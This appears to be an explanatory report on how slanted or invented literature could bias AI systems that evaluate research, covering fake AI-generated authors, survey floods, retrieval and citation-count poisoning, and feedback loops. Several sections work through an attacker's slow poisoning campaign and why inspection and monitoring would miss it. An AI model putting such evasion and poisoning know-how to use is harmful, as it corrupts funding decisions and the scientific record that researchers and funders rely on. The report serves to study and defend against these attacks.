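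Zhao and colleagues could see the increase because they used a fixed period before 2023 as a baseline. But the last step of their method relied on citation records that change over time. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented title would pass if enough authors copied it. They found a growing number of references to works that seem not to exist but that other papers already cite, and they warn that this may make the problem harder to detect.

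#### Authors who do not exist

Language models asked to invent an expert tend to use the same few names. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used this tendency to search for machine-made papers. One version of Anthropic's Claude named its expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of trials, often with a colleague called Marcus Chen, while a version of Google's Gemini tended to use Aris Thorne.

A search of Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, found 1,655 records attributed to two journals that do not exist. The most frequently listed author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the search was for the journals and not for her. Most of the records were uploaded within two months, at about 25 a day.

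One profile on the networking site ResearchGate grew far more slowly. It listed 35 papers, uploaded between August 2023 and April 2026, or about one a month. They covered unrelated subjects such as oil refining, farming advice and medical imaging, and several had co-authors with the telltale names. At that pace, the count of arrivals would take 20 years to raise an alarm. Brzozowski and Chung noticed the profile because of the names, but this clue may not last. Newer Claude models produce the names less often, and Brzozowski told Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that the names may soon stop identifying which model wrote a text, since all models now train on a web full of them.

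Nobody knows what the Zenodo records were for. The false dates show that someone meant to deceive, but they are equally consistent with padding a CV and with trying to influence evaluators. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the 1,655 records, though it listed two papers by another invented author.

#### A flood of surveys

Survey papers matter more than most papers because they restate other people's results and a retriever is likely to return them for many questions. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. The yearly number rose steeply after 2022, and so did the average score from a detector of AI-written text. More authors were posting over three surveys in a month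 with hardly any collaborators. More than five surveys on one new technical standard appeared in about a month.

Lin and colleagues fear that such surveys will cite one another and make better work harder to find, which they call "literature poisoning". The term can mislead here, because the process they describe has no attacker. Their evidence is uneven, since detectors of AI text make mistakes and the finding that any two surveys shared 60 to 70% of their references comes from just ten papers on one topic.

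If bland surveys are becoming more common, a slow campaign would be hard to detect. Someone who wanted to restate one laboratory's result on material A could do it in a survey that resembles many others.

### Nothing to check a verdict against

Invented references can be checked by looking up their titles. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common for authors to cite real papers for claims those papers do not make, and reliable ways to detect this are still being developed. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch of inaccurate and biased citations, "We are far from being able to even detect them".

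A judgment that research line A is more promising than line B is even harder to check. In most of the poisoning experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and could count how often the system missed it. A funder who follows an evaluator's advice might wait five years for results from the projects on A. The rejected projects on B never produce results, so the funder cannot find out whether they would have done better.

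Even with results from both sides, chance would hide a moderate bias. Suppose 20% of the projects an unbiased evaluator picks succeed, compared with 15% of those a biased one picks. By the same standards as before (a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power), telling the two evaluators apart would take about 700 finished projects from each, which is more than most fields have.

A gradual shift in the verdicts isn't suspicious in itself either. Evaluators are supposed to change their assessments as evidence comes in, so if scores for line A rise slowly over four years, the obvious explanation is that A is improving.

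Inspecting records one at a time doesn't work if planted abstracts match honest ones on everything the inspection measures. Any test applied to a single abstract will then flag both kinds equally often, and a stricter test will reject more honest work without separating the two any better.

The twenty accurate summaries all favour material A. If half of all true results favour A, the chance that a fair selection of twenty would all favour it is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. Taken together, the summaries therefore reveal the campaign. But the monitor can only do this calculation after learning that these twenty belong together, and the index already holds about a thousand abstracts that support A. Searching blindly for suspicious groups would not help, because 2,000 abstracts form about two million pairs and 1.3 billion sets of three.

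Starting from the verdict narrows the search to the ten abstracts the evaluator read. Removing each in turn, as Guo did in the citation tests, could show which ones influenced the verdict, but not whether anyone had planted them. It also takes a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of the memories that AI agents store, notes that this method requires rerunning the agent once for each memory tested. Ten abstracts would need ten reruns, plus 45 more to test every pair.

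Specialist vocabulary also makes planted records harder to detect. Thornton planted pairs of documents that were meant to appear in the results for one harmful question but not for harmless ones. In a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, six of nine attacks stayed hidden from harmless searches. In a Wikipedia collection, none of nine did, nor did any of 25 in a larger test, because the technical terms were so unusual there that the documents kept turning up. A literature index on batteries is more like the security collection. However, only one of the nine attacks on the security collection both stayed hidden and returned its two documents together for the harmful question.

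### What a slow campaign leaves behind

An attacker who works over four years also leaves evidence throughout that time, most of it public. Such evidence can be useful, as the Zenodo case shows. The uploaders chose the publication dates that readers see, and claimed years from 2020 to 2023. But DataCite, which registers Zenodo's permanent identifiers, stamps each record with a date that uploaders cannot change. For 99% of the records, that date fell in March or April 2026. Anyone can compare the two dates, even years later.

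A slow campaign also needs several identities, real or invented, because a single author who posted two abstracts a month for four years, all in favour of material A, would attract attention. If the attacker uses twenty identities and each has a 5% chance of exposure during the campaign, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64%. Repositories are also making identities harder to create and keep. Since January 2026, an institutional email address has no longer been enough for a newcomer to post on arXiv without a personal endorsement, and Maiberg reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work.

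One exposed identity can lead to the others through shared co-authors, reference lists or payment records. Once investigators know which twenty abstracts belong together, they can use the one-in-a-million calculation and no longer need to watch 40 arrivals a month for a faint excess. They could also check evaluators' logs, if anyone kept them, to see which verdicts the abstracts had influenced. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) already studies how to trace a false answer to the text responsible.

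A slow campaign has other disadvantages for the attacker. Developers replace their embedding models, and an abstract that ranked ninth under the old model may rank fortieth under the new one. Legitimate new papers also keep competing for the same ten places. An attacker who cannot see an evaluator's searches may not know whether the campaign is working.

The risk of exposure deters some actors more than others. A scientist who buys citations could lose their career. A firm that pays real researchers for true but selected results needs no false identities, and an index would have no grounds to remove its records. The evidence would be in private contracts and unpublished studies, which an insider would probably have to reveal. By then, funders might have spent several years' budgets on material A.

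## How far do automated verdicts on research move with what is retrieved?

The patent holder's campaign works only if slanted abstracts change the scores that proposals on materials A and B receive. In the most direct test so far, slanted background moved scores by no more than about a third of a point out of ten. A shift of that size could change the decision only for proposals close to the line between acceptance and rejection.

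### A flattering or gloomy picture of the field

For *When AI reviews science*, Wang and colleagues took 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, 25 each from oral presentations, spotlights, posters and rejections, and removed anything that identified the authors. Two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, scored each paper from 0 to 10. In what the team calls contextual poisoning, the models also scored the papers alongside curated summaries of related work that made the field look either flourishing or stagnant.

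For comparison, they told the models that a paper came from a world-leading laboratory or a lesser-known institution, and they rewrote key claims in cautious, neutral or bold language. The table gives the average change in score, with asterisks marking changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What the team changed | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Field described as flourishing | +0.16* | +0.03 |
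| Field described as stagnant | −0.06 | −0.31* |
| Paper attributed to a leading laboratory | +0.21* | +0.29* |
| Paper attributed to a lesser-known institution | −0.85* | −0.59* |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52* | −0.26* |
| Claims reworded neutrally | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10* | −0.24* |

Only one of the four context effects is well supported. GPT 5.1's fall of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.46 to −0.17 and would remain statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. Gemini's rise of 0.16, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.29, probably would not. Neither model clearly moved in both directions.

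Someone promoting line A cares about the gap between A and B. Scores differed by 0.22 points for Gemini and 0.34 for GPT 5.1 between a flattering and a gloomy description of the field. Between the two institutional labels, they differed by 1.06 and 0.88 respectively, so one sentence about the authors' employer changed the scores far more than a biased account of the whole field.

Wang and colleagues describe the test as a practical proxy for slowly corrupting a citation database or abstract repository, but it is a loose one. They gave the summaries directly to the models, so no retriever had to select them, and the summaries were all biased in the same direction. In the battery index, honest abstracts would still take some of the ten places. The team also reports no condition with balanced summaries, so part of the change may come from adding any summaries at all. They measured only single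 reviews, and inferred from these that small biases would build up and steer a field.

Other features of the test may lead it to understate the danger. The models were given a full paper, whereas an evaluator of proposals has less information and may rely more on what it retrieves. The summaries also described only the state of the field. They did not contradict the paper's claims, or introduce a new criterion as the agenda-seeding pages did in the shopping experiment.

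### Novelty judges and the papers they are given

Few experiments on novelty assessment vary the retrieved papers while keeping everything else the same. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) comes closest. Liu and Zhai scored each paper against different pools of earlier work, using 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. If someone adds a copy of a paper to the pool, for example, its novelty score should fall. None of the ten systems they tested did well on every test.

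Two of the systems compare embedding vectors. One measures the distance to the nearest earlier paper, and the other measures how densely earlier papers surround the new one. Both detected copies and paraphrases almost every time. Liu and Zhai then paraphrased a quarter of a paper's claims and inserted each into a different earlier paper. The nearest-paper score fell for 66% of papers and the density score for 53%, which is little better than chance. Scattering a few claims across many records, as a slow campaign might, therefore doesn't reliably lower the novelty score these systems give a rival's paper.

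When the pool contains all of a paper's claims, the novelty score should fall more if they all appear in one earlier paper than if they are spread across several. This happened for 69% of papers with the nearest-paper measure but only 7% with the density measure, because density responds more to several moderately close papers than to one near-duplicate. An attacker would therefore need one very similar record to lower the nearest-paper score and a cluster of related records to lower the density score.

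A third system, RAG-Novelty, has a language model rate a paper after reading it together with retrieved neighbours. Its ratings correlated with human reviewers' scores for technical novelty at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When Liu and Zhai replaced the neighbours' summaries with those retrieved for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The system also failed to detect a word-for-word copy of the paper in the pool. They conclude that the rating came mainly from the title and abstract. Poisoning the index could hardly mislead such a system, because it makes little use of retrieved papers even when the index is sound.

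Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six language models as novelty judges, with and without five retrieved abstracts. On a mixture of human- and machine-written ideas, adding the abstracts changed the judges' accuracy score (macro-F1, out of 100) by between −2.0 and +5.2 points. Removing a warning against trivial contributions from the prompt changed it by between −8.2 and +12.7 points. When the judges instead chose the more novel of two ideas, telling them that reviewers had found only one of them novel could reverse more than half of the verdicts.

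These results suggest that a developer who edits a prompt could change verdicts more than the retrieved papers do. But the abstracts in this study were honest, and an average can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. A new prompt would presumably affect lines A and B similarly, whereas slanted abstracts would favour one of them.

Other studies indicate that the choice of papers matters, but they don't measure how much a biased choice would matter. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* reports that changing how its tool re-ranked search results changed about 30% of the ten most relevant papers. It tested this only on ideas that were not novel, because a label of "novel" can depend on which papers the tool retrieves. *GraphMind* (2025) reports that models using their own web search judged novelty less well than a system supplied with more relevant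 papers. *NovBench* (2026) found that retrieval made written assessments clearer, but suggests that it may also have distracted the model from what was new in the paper.

None of these experiments planted slanted abstracts in a literature index and measured how an evaluator then rated a proposal.

### When citations become training data

A manipulated index can also affect evaluators that never search it, if developers trained them on its records. Three recent systems learned from the scholarly record in different ways, and an inflated citation count would enter each at a different point.

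#### SPARK

*SPARK* (Sanyal, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates research ideas and filters them. The filter uses JUDGE, a reviewing model trained on 600,000 peer reviews. JUDGE reads an idea's title and abstract and writes several critiques, which another model uses to decide whether to accept or reject the idea.

JUDGE was not trained on citation counts and does not receive them as input. They could still affect an earlier step, because SPARK searches sources such as arXiv and Google Scholar before it proposes ideas. If a search engine ranks highly cited papers higher, an inflated count could put a paper among the first results. SPARK then re-ranks passages by relevance and variety, which should remove some of that advantage. If the paper is still selected, its concepts and open problems can shape the ideas SPARK generates. The effect of a false count is therefore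 indirect and probably weak.

#### ReviewGuard

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, made citations the training target. They first taught a small language model to write reviews, then trained it to give high ratings to papers that later attracted many citations, using counts from Semantic Scholar. The target rating t for a paper with c citations is

t = min(10, c/5)

and the reward for giving it the rating r is

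R = 10 − 1.8 |r − t|

with a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7.

Suppose a paper on material A has 20 genuine citations, so its target is 4. A rating of 4 earns a reward of 10, and a rating of 7 earns 4.6. If someone adds 15 false citations, the target becomes 7, so a rating of 7 earns 10 and a rating of 4 earns 4.6. The training program generates four reviews of each paper and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average, so it pushes the model towards a rating of 7. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought would move an uncited paper from the bottom of the scale to the top.

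One paper with an inflated citation count among the 5,567 used at this stage would probably change little. If many papers on one topic had inflated counts, the model could learn to associate that topic's vocabulary with high ratings and then overrate new papers on it that nobody had tampered with. A count built up over three years has the same effect as one bought in a week, since the formula uses only the total.

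Rasool and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the citation counts used for training, and they did not test citation stuffing. The references that Technoscience Academy added to its Crossref deposits show that this assumption can fail, at least for databases that copy such deposits. Rasool and colleagues intend their system to be an optional signal that an editor can ignore, which would limit the damage.

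#### Scientific Judge

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, and the one with more citations counts as better. The team kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. The model reads both titles and abstracts and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper.

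If two battery papers, one on A and one on B, have 10 citations each, the pair has no winner and the team would leave it out. Eight false citations for the A paper make the score 18 to 10, which passes both tests, and the pair enters the training set with A as the better paper. Reversing a pair is harder. If B leads by 20 to 10, the A paper needs 19 false citations, because 29 is the lowest count whose lead over 20 is at least 30% of the count itself. One paper can appear in several pairs, so the same false citations may change several labels. Matching papers by subfield removes differences between fields, but it also often pairs rivals such as A and B.

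Tong and colleagues then used a version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, it generates a group of ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. In a group of five, each idea has four comparisons, so one verdict swayed by false citations changes its reward by 0.25. Over many such rounds, Scientific Thinker would learn to propose more of the kinds of ideas the judge picks. Inflated citation counts could also affect training directly, because the team chose highly cited papers as starting points.

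The judge's training affects the ideas. Three other language models compared ideas from the larger version of Scientific Thinker with ideas from the same model before training, and preferred the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the judge used in training was an ordinary model without citation training.

Nobody has tested what false citations would do to either model. A few hundred altered pairs out of 720,341 might have no measurable effect, or might matter only for ideas about batteries.

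### Easier ways to raise a score

An author can get a better automated score for one paper by rewriting its text, without poisoning an index. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 conference submissions in response to an AI review, without any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

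Rewriting a paper's abstract can be enough to change an automated reviewer's recommendation. In an example from *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), three rewrites of one paper's abstract each moved GPT 5.4 Mini's recommendation from borderline reject to borderline accept. Abstracts make up about 3.5% of the text in the papers tested.

AI reviewers can also accept fabricated research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a program write papers with invented results, and AI reviewers accepted up to 18% of them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. Their 2025 preprint reported a maximum of 82%, so earlier accounts of the work overstate the danger compared with the published version.

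Rewriting a paper can change only that paper's score, while slanted literature could also lower the scores of rivals' papers. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the only solid effect of context was a reduction in scores.

### When half a point matters

In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang and colleagues warn that a change in score with the same scientific content shows that the evaluator is sensitive, but not that any venue would decide differently.

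Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals on line A and 100 equally good ones on line B. The evaluator's scores for each line follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and every proposal that scores at least 6 is funded. About 16 from each line pass. If slanted literature lowers all of B's scores by half a point, only 7 of its proposals pass. The nine that drop out would have scored between 6 and 6.5, and the outcome for the other 91 doesn't change.

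Many funders have a fixed budget and fund the top-ranked proposals, whatever their scores. The places that B loses then go to A. The table compares the two rules, assuming the budget covers 32 proposals.

| Change in B's scores | Funded with a pass mark of 6 (A / B) | Funded from a fixed budget (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| −0.31 | 16 / 10 | 20 / 12 |
| −0.5 | 16 / 7 | 22 / 10 |

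The middle row uses GPT 5.1's response to the gloomy summaries. A shift of less than a third of a point, which nobody would notice in a single review, gives A 20 of the 32 grants. The result depends on how widely the scores vary. If they were twice as spread out, and the pass mark still admitted 16 from each line before any shift, a loss of half a point would leave B with 11 successful proposals instead of 7.

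An average shift can also hide larger individual ones. If an evaluator gives only whole-number scores, an average fall of 0.31 could mean that 31 papers in 100 lose a full point and the rest lose nothing.

Averaging the scores of several AI reviewers would not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues prove in their preprint that averaging makes chance decision errors exponentially rarer as the number of reviewers grows, though the improvement is slowest for papers near the threshold. The proof assumes that the reviewers err independently. Reviewers who read the same ten slanted abstracts would tend to err in the same direction, and averaging their scores would not remove that error.

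### What people still correct

Human reviewers know things they did not learn from the evaluator's ten abstracts. A battery researcher may know of a strong result on B that the evaluator did not retrieve, or may have heard at a conference that nobody can reproduce a result on A. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because their expertise differs, and that fooling one reviewer does not help fool the next.

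In a comparison of human and AI scores for 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score about 71% of the time. The final decisions therefore followed human scores more closely. This doesn't prove that the humans judged better, since the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

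Careful human judgement is slow. Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs of ideas, each with one from a highly rated paper and one from a language model. Their strongest AI judge had chosen wrongly in 25 of these pairs. The professor, who did not know where the ideas came from, chose the human idea every time but needed about five hours.

Human review is also less independent of AI than it looks. A detector classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, although reviewers had submitted them through the ordinary process. Reviewers and editors who do their own reading often use the same indexes as the automated evaluators, so they could see the same false citation counts.

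Editors can overrule a score only if they see the paper. A system such as SPARK can reject an idea before anyone reads it, and a generator trained on skewed preferences may never propose it.

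## Could a skewed supply of literature decide which research lines grow?

A small bias in one round of grants could add to the bias in the next. Suppose an attacker slightly skews an index towards favourable abstracts on battery material A, and a funder who follows an automated evaluator's scores backs a few more projects on A than the evidence warrants. Papers from those projects enter the index, giving the evaluator even more favourable material on A when it scores the next proposals. The attacker could then stop, because honest scientists would be supplying the abstracts.

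If this loop works, a shift of a third of a point in a few scores could decide which material gets studied at all; otherwise, the harm stays about as small as the shift. Researchers have simulated some parts of the loop and measured others, though mostly without including an automated evaluator.

### A model of the loop

Let p be line A's share of the papers that an evaluator draws on. The odds are p/(1 − p), and their logarithm, the log-odds, is zero when the two lines are level and positive when A leads. Suppose each round of evaluation, funding and publication multiplies the log-odds by a constant a, so that the new share p′ satisfies

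ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p))

The table starts A at 52%.

| Multiplier a | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53.0% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| 1.1 | 52.2% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 51.6% | 50.7% | 50.2% |

This is only an illustration and does not use a measured value of a. The outcome depends on whether evaluation amplifies a lead (a above 1) or corrects it (a below 1), and by how much.

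A funder could use both kinds of evaluator, since one that judges promise amplifies a research line's lead in the literature and a novelty checker corrects it. Someone who planted abstracts to lower line B's novelty scores would also raise B's share of the index.

The model also overstates how fast the loop would run, because it counts only each round's new papers, while a real index keeps the old ones. If the battery index starts with 2,000 abstracts, 52% of them on A, and adds 480 a year whose log-odds of being on A are 1.5 times those of the existing stock, A's share after ten years is only about 53.5%. A retriever that favours recent papers would give a result between this figure and the model's.

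A continuing campaign would still do harm despite correction. If a is 0.8, someone who kept adding two abstracts on A to every forty honest ones would hold A's share at about 60%. The share would drift back towards half only after the campaign ended.

### Sharing only the favourable results

Tobacco companies ran this sort of campaign on human readers. In 1952 Reader's Digest brought the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer to a mass audience, and the next year researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. Six companies hired a public relations firm and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet stressed research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. The tobacco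 company Brown & Williamson stated the aim as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo quoted by Gyevnár and colleagues.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a simulation to test whether such a strategy could work without false data. Their abstract model can be pictured as a choice between two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random degrees of confidence that it is better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment try it on n patients, while the others use the old one and learn nothing new. All of them then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

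Policymakers run no studies. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs in the same way the scientists do. A propagandist sees every study and passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked. All of these studies are genuine, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists.

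The method works because chance produces unfavourable studies of a good treatment. If the success rate is either 55% or 45%, a study with s successes in n patients multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by

(0.55/0.45)^(2s − n)

Six successes in ten multiply the odds by about 1.5, and four in ten multiply them by about 0.67. When the true success rate is 55%, the share of studies that give misleading results depends heavily on their size.

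| Patients per study | Studies in which the new treatment works less than half the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% |

Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, and twenty scientists each run a ten-patient study of it in every round. About five of the studies will count against it, and a propagandist sends those five to a policymaker. If the policymaker also hears from ten of the scientists, their odds that the new treatment is better will typically fall by about two-thirds in a round. If they hear from all twenty, the odds will typically more than double. The odds typically rise once the policymaker hears from at least 16 of the 20.

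Weatherall and colleagues call this a tug of war. In their simulations, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the difference between the treatments was large, and when studies were big. In many settings of the model, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more chance failures to choose from. A long scientific debate also did more damage than a short one when the propagandist had the upper hand.

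The team tested a second strategy, in which the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the unfavourable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and a treatment that works 55% of the time, a single study would almost certainly support the treatment, but a thousand one-patient studies would yield about 450 publishable failures. Weatherall and colleagues still consider the first strategy, which uses other people's results, better value in a large field with small studies, because those results cost the propagandist nothing to produce and nobody can dismiss them as industry science.

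An evaluator that reads ten abstracts out of 2,000 is like a policymaker who listens to very few scientists. It may also mistake three restatements of a result for three results. The simulated policymakers could make the same mistake by counting a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When the team prevented this, the propagandist became less effective, especially against policymakers in touch with many scientists.

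The tobacco comparison has limits. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot show what delayed regulation, which could also have been due to smoking being common even among doctors and legislators, or to the industry giving money to politicians. They argue that the model and the historical record together make the industry's strategy a likely cause. The policymakers in the model also trust every result they hear, which a good evaluator need not do. They never influence the scientists, so the model shows how outside opinion can diverge from the science while the science itself is unaffected. For the loop to occur, money must also change what scientists do.

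### Funding the scientists who already agree

Holman and Bruner (2017) supply that step in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, starting from a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The Harvard professor Bernard Lown warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more optimistic and measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular. This took days or weeks, whereas a survival study took years and cost far more.

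Drug companies funded researchers who were optimistic about the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, companies cancelled the contracts. Morganroth kept the same views, published prolifically and chaired the conference on how regulators should judge such drugs. The quick measure gradually became the standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

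Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anybody, because a company could find scientists whose methods already happened to favour its product and help them do more of the same work. They call this industrial selection.

To rule out unconscious bias, they simulated twenty scientists whose beliefs do not respond to money at all. Each scientist compares giving a drug with withholding it, and withholding is in fact better (a 50% success rate against 45%). Their methods differ, so each one measures success rates that are somewhat too high or too low. They run between 50 and 100 trials a round, share the results and update their beliefs. Now and then one leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others. The chance of learning from scientist k is

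P(k) = Eₖ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₂₀)

where E is the number of trials a scientist runs per round. Industry gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

The funded scientist therefore produces more of the evidence that everyone reads and also trains more of the next generation. If all twenty scientists run 75 trials each, each has a 5% chance of training the newcomer. Giving one of them an extra 100 trials raises that scientist's chance to 11%. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. Industry had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because there were no differences in method to select among.

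A public funder could make things worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a funder that supported every scientist who ran at least 75 trials a round. A scientist with 60 trials would not qualify alone, but industry funding for 20 more would raise the total to 80, and the scientist would receive both grants. This merit-based policy moved the community further from the truth. Public funding helped when the funder ignored industry-funded trials in deciding who qualified.

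An automated evaluator that rewards output or citations resembles the merit-based funder, and one trained on citation counts may have that preference built in. The patent holder for material A could pay groups whose test methods suit A, wait for their papers to fill the index, and rely on the evaluator to score those groups highly. Every record would be real and give its authors' honest views. The tobacco industry did something similar when it supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos. His work was sound and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which was useful to companies that wanted attention on causes other than cigarettes.

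### Do language models favour papers that are already prominent?

Whether automated evaluation amplifies a skew in the literature depends partly on which papers language models select. In reference lists, they tend to select famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that those that existed had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while typical papers in the same four fields had 50 to 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent, highly cited work in prestigious venues, and favoured incremental research over disruptive research.

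Those comparisons cannot separate fame from quality, since a famous paper may also be the best answer. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues separated the two experimentally in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026). They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. Then they swapped the authors, affiliations, venues and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged.

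The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, and in 22 to 27% for the three strongest models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the team used the models' default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. But it is hard to explain by chance why the models favored prominent papers' labels. The most prominent papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations under their own labels, but 32.5% under obscure papers' labels.

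Inflating a paper's record had a much smaller effect. When the team gave middling papers elite venues and affiliations, higher author rankings and three to five times as many citations, their share of recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. In a pilot with three small models, venue mattered most, and citation counts had less than half as much influence. Bought citations alone would therefore probably do little at this stage, although they could still help a paper reach the list of candidates.

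Telling the models to ignore prestige reduced the changes from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in their explanations fell far more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so someone who audited only the explanations would overestimate the improvement.

Models can also prefer some papers to others without any sign of status. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, replaced the authors with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from three companies then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite ten.

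The twelve papers each model cited most received 23 to 30% of its citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it had been shown each of them about thirty times. Preferences were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.65, and favoured core methods and theory over applications. They persisted when other models reworded all the abstracts, so they depend on the content.

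Combining evaluators from different companies may therefore cancel out only part of their biases. Using all eleven models equally removed only 28% of the excess concentration, and the best mixture the team could find still left more than half of it. Eight human experts who did the same task showed no detectable shared preference. That comparison is limited because the experts completed only 53 of the 120 tasks, and one person did most of those. Still, even the least concentrated model showed a far stronger preference than any the team thought it could have missed in the experts.

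Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the exercise for twelve rounds with eight of the models, adding the machine-written papers to the collection each time. By the end, the models cited a real paper 63% of the times they saw one, up from 33%, but real papers' share of all citations had fallen to 15.6% because they had become so rare. The preference did not strengthen with repetition, and the models hardly agreed on which machine-written papers to favour. The experiment left out an essential part of the loop, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in the next round, whereas it would in an index that sorts by citations.

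AI search tools may not find the unusual papers either. In tests for *SciNet* (2026), the best system's first fifty results contained 1.5% of the most novel papers and 4.7% of the most disruptive ones. New lines of research are likely to begin with such papers.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the behavior of working scientists. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2.1 million preprints to compare authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. Relative to authors who showed no such signs, they became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were about four months newer and slightly less cited. Readers who reached arXiv through Microsoft's Bing also moved to newer and less-cited papers after Bing gained an AI chatbot in February 2023.

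Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause, because the authors who took up AI may have been changing in other ways. Their data also end in June 2024, before AI research agents became common. Still, the result shows that a preference measured in a laboratory may not carry over into what people cite. Scientists choose which suggestions to keep, and a chatbot connected to a search engine can find papers that a model would not name on its own.

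### Narrower topics, uncertain causes

If AI were already amplifying popular lines, research that uses it should cover less ground, and several studies find that it does. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They converted papers into vectors and measured the spread of equal-sized samples. The AI papers covered 4.63% less ground, and later papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations.

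Those rewards could draw more people into the same areas, in a kind of feedback loop. But most of these papers used older techniques such as image classifiers, and the pattern could have arisen without any evaluator or literature search. Hao and colleagues point to data as a major factor, because AI methods work best where data are plentiful. They found almost no relation between a topic's funding priority and its uptake of AI, so their results do not suggest that funders drove the pattern.

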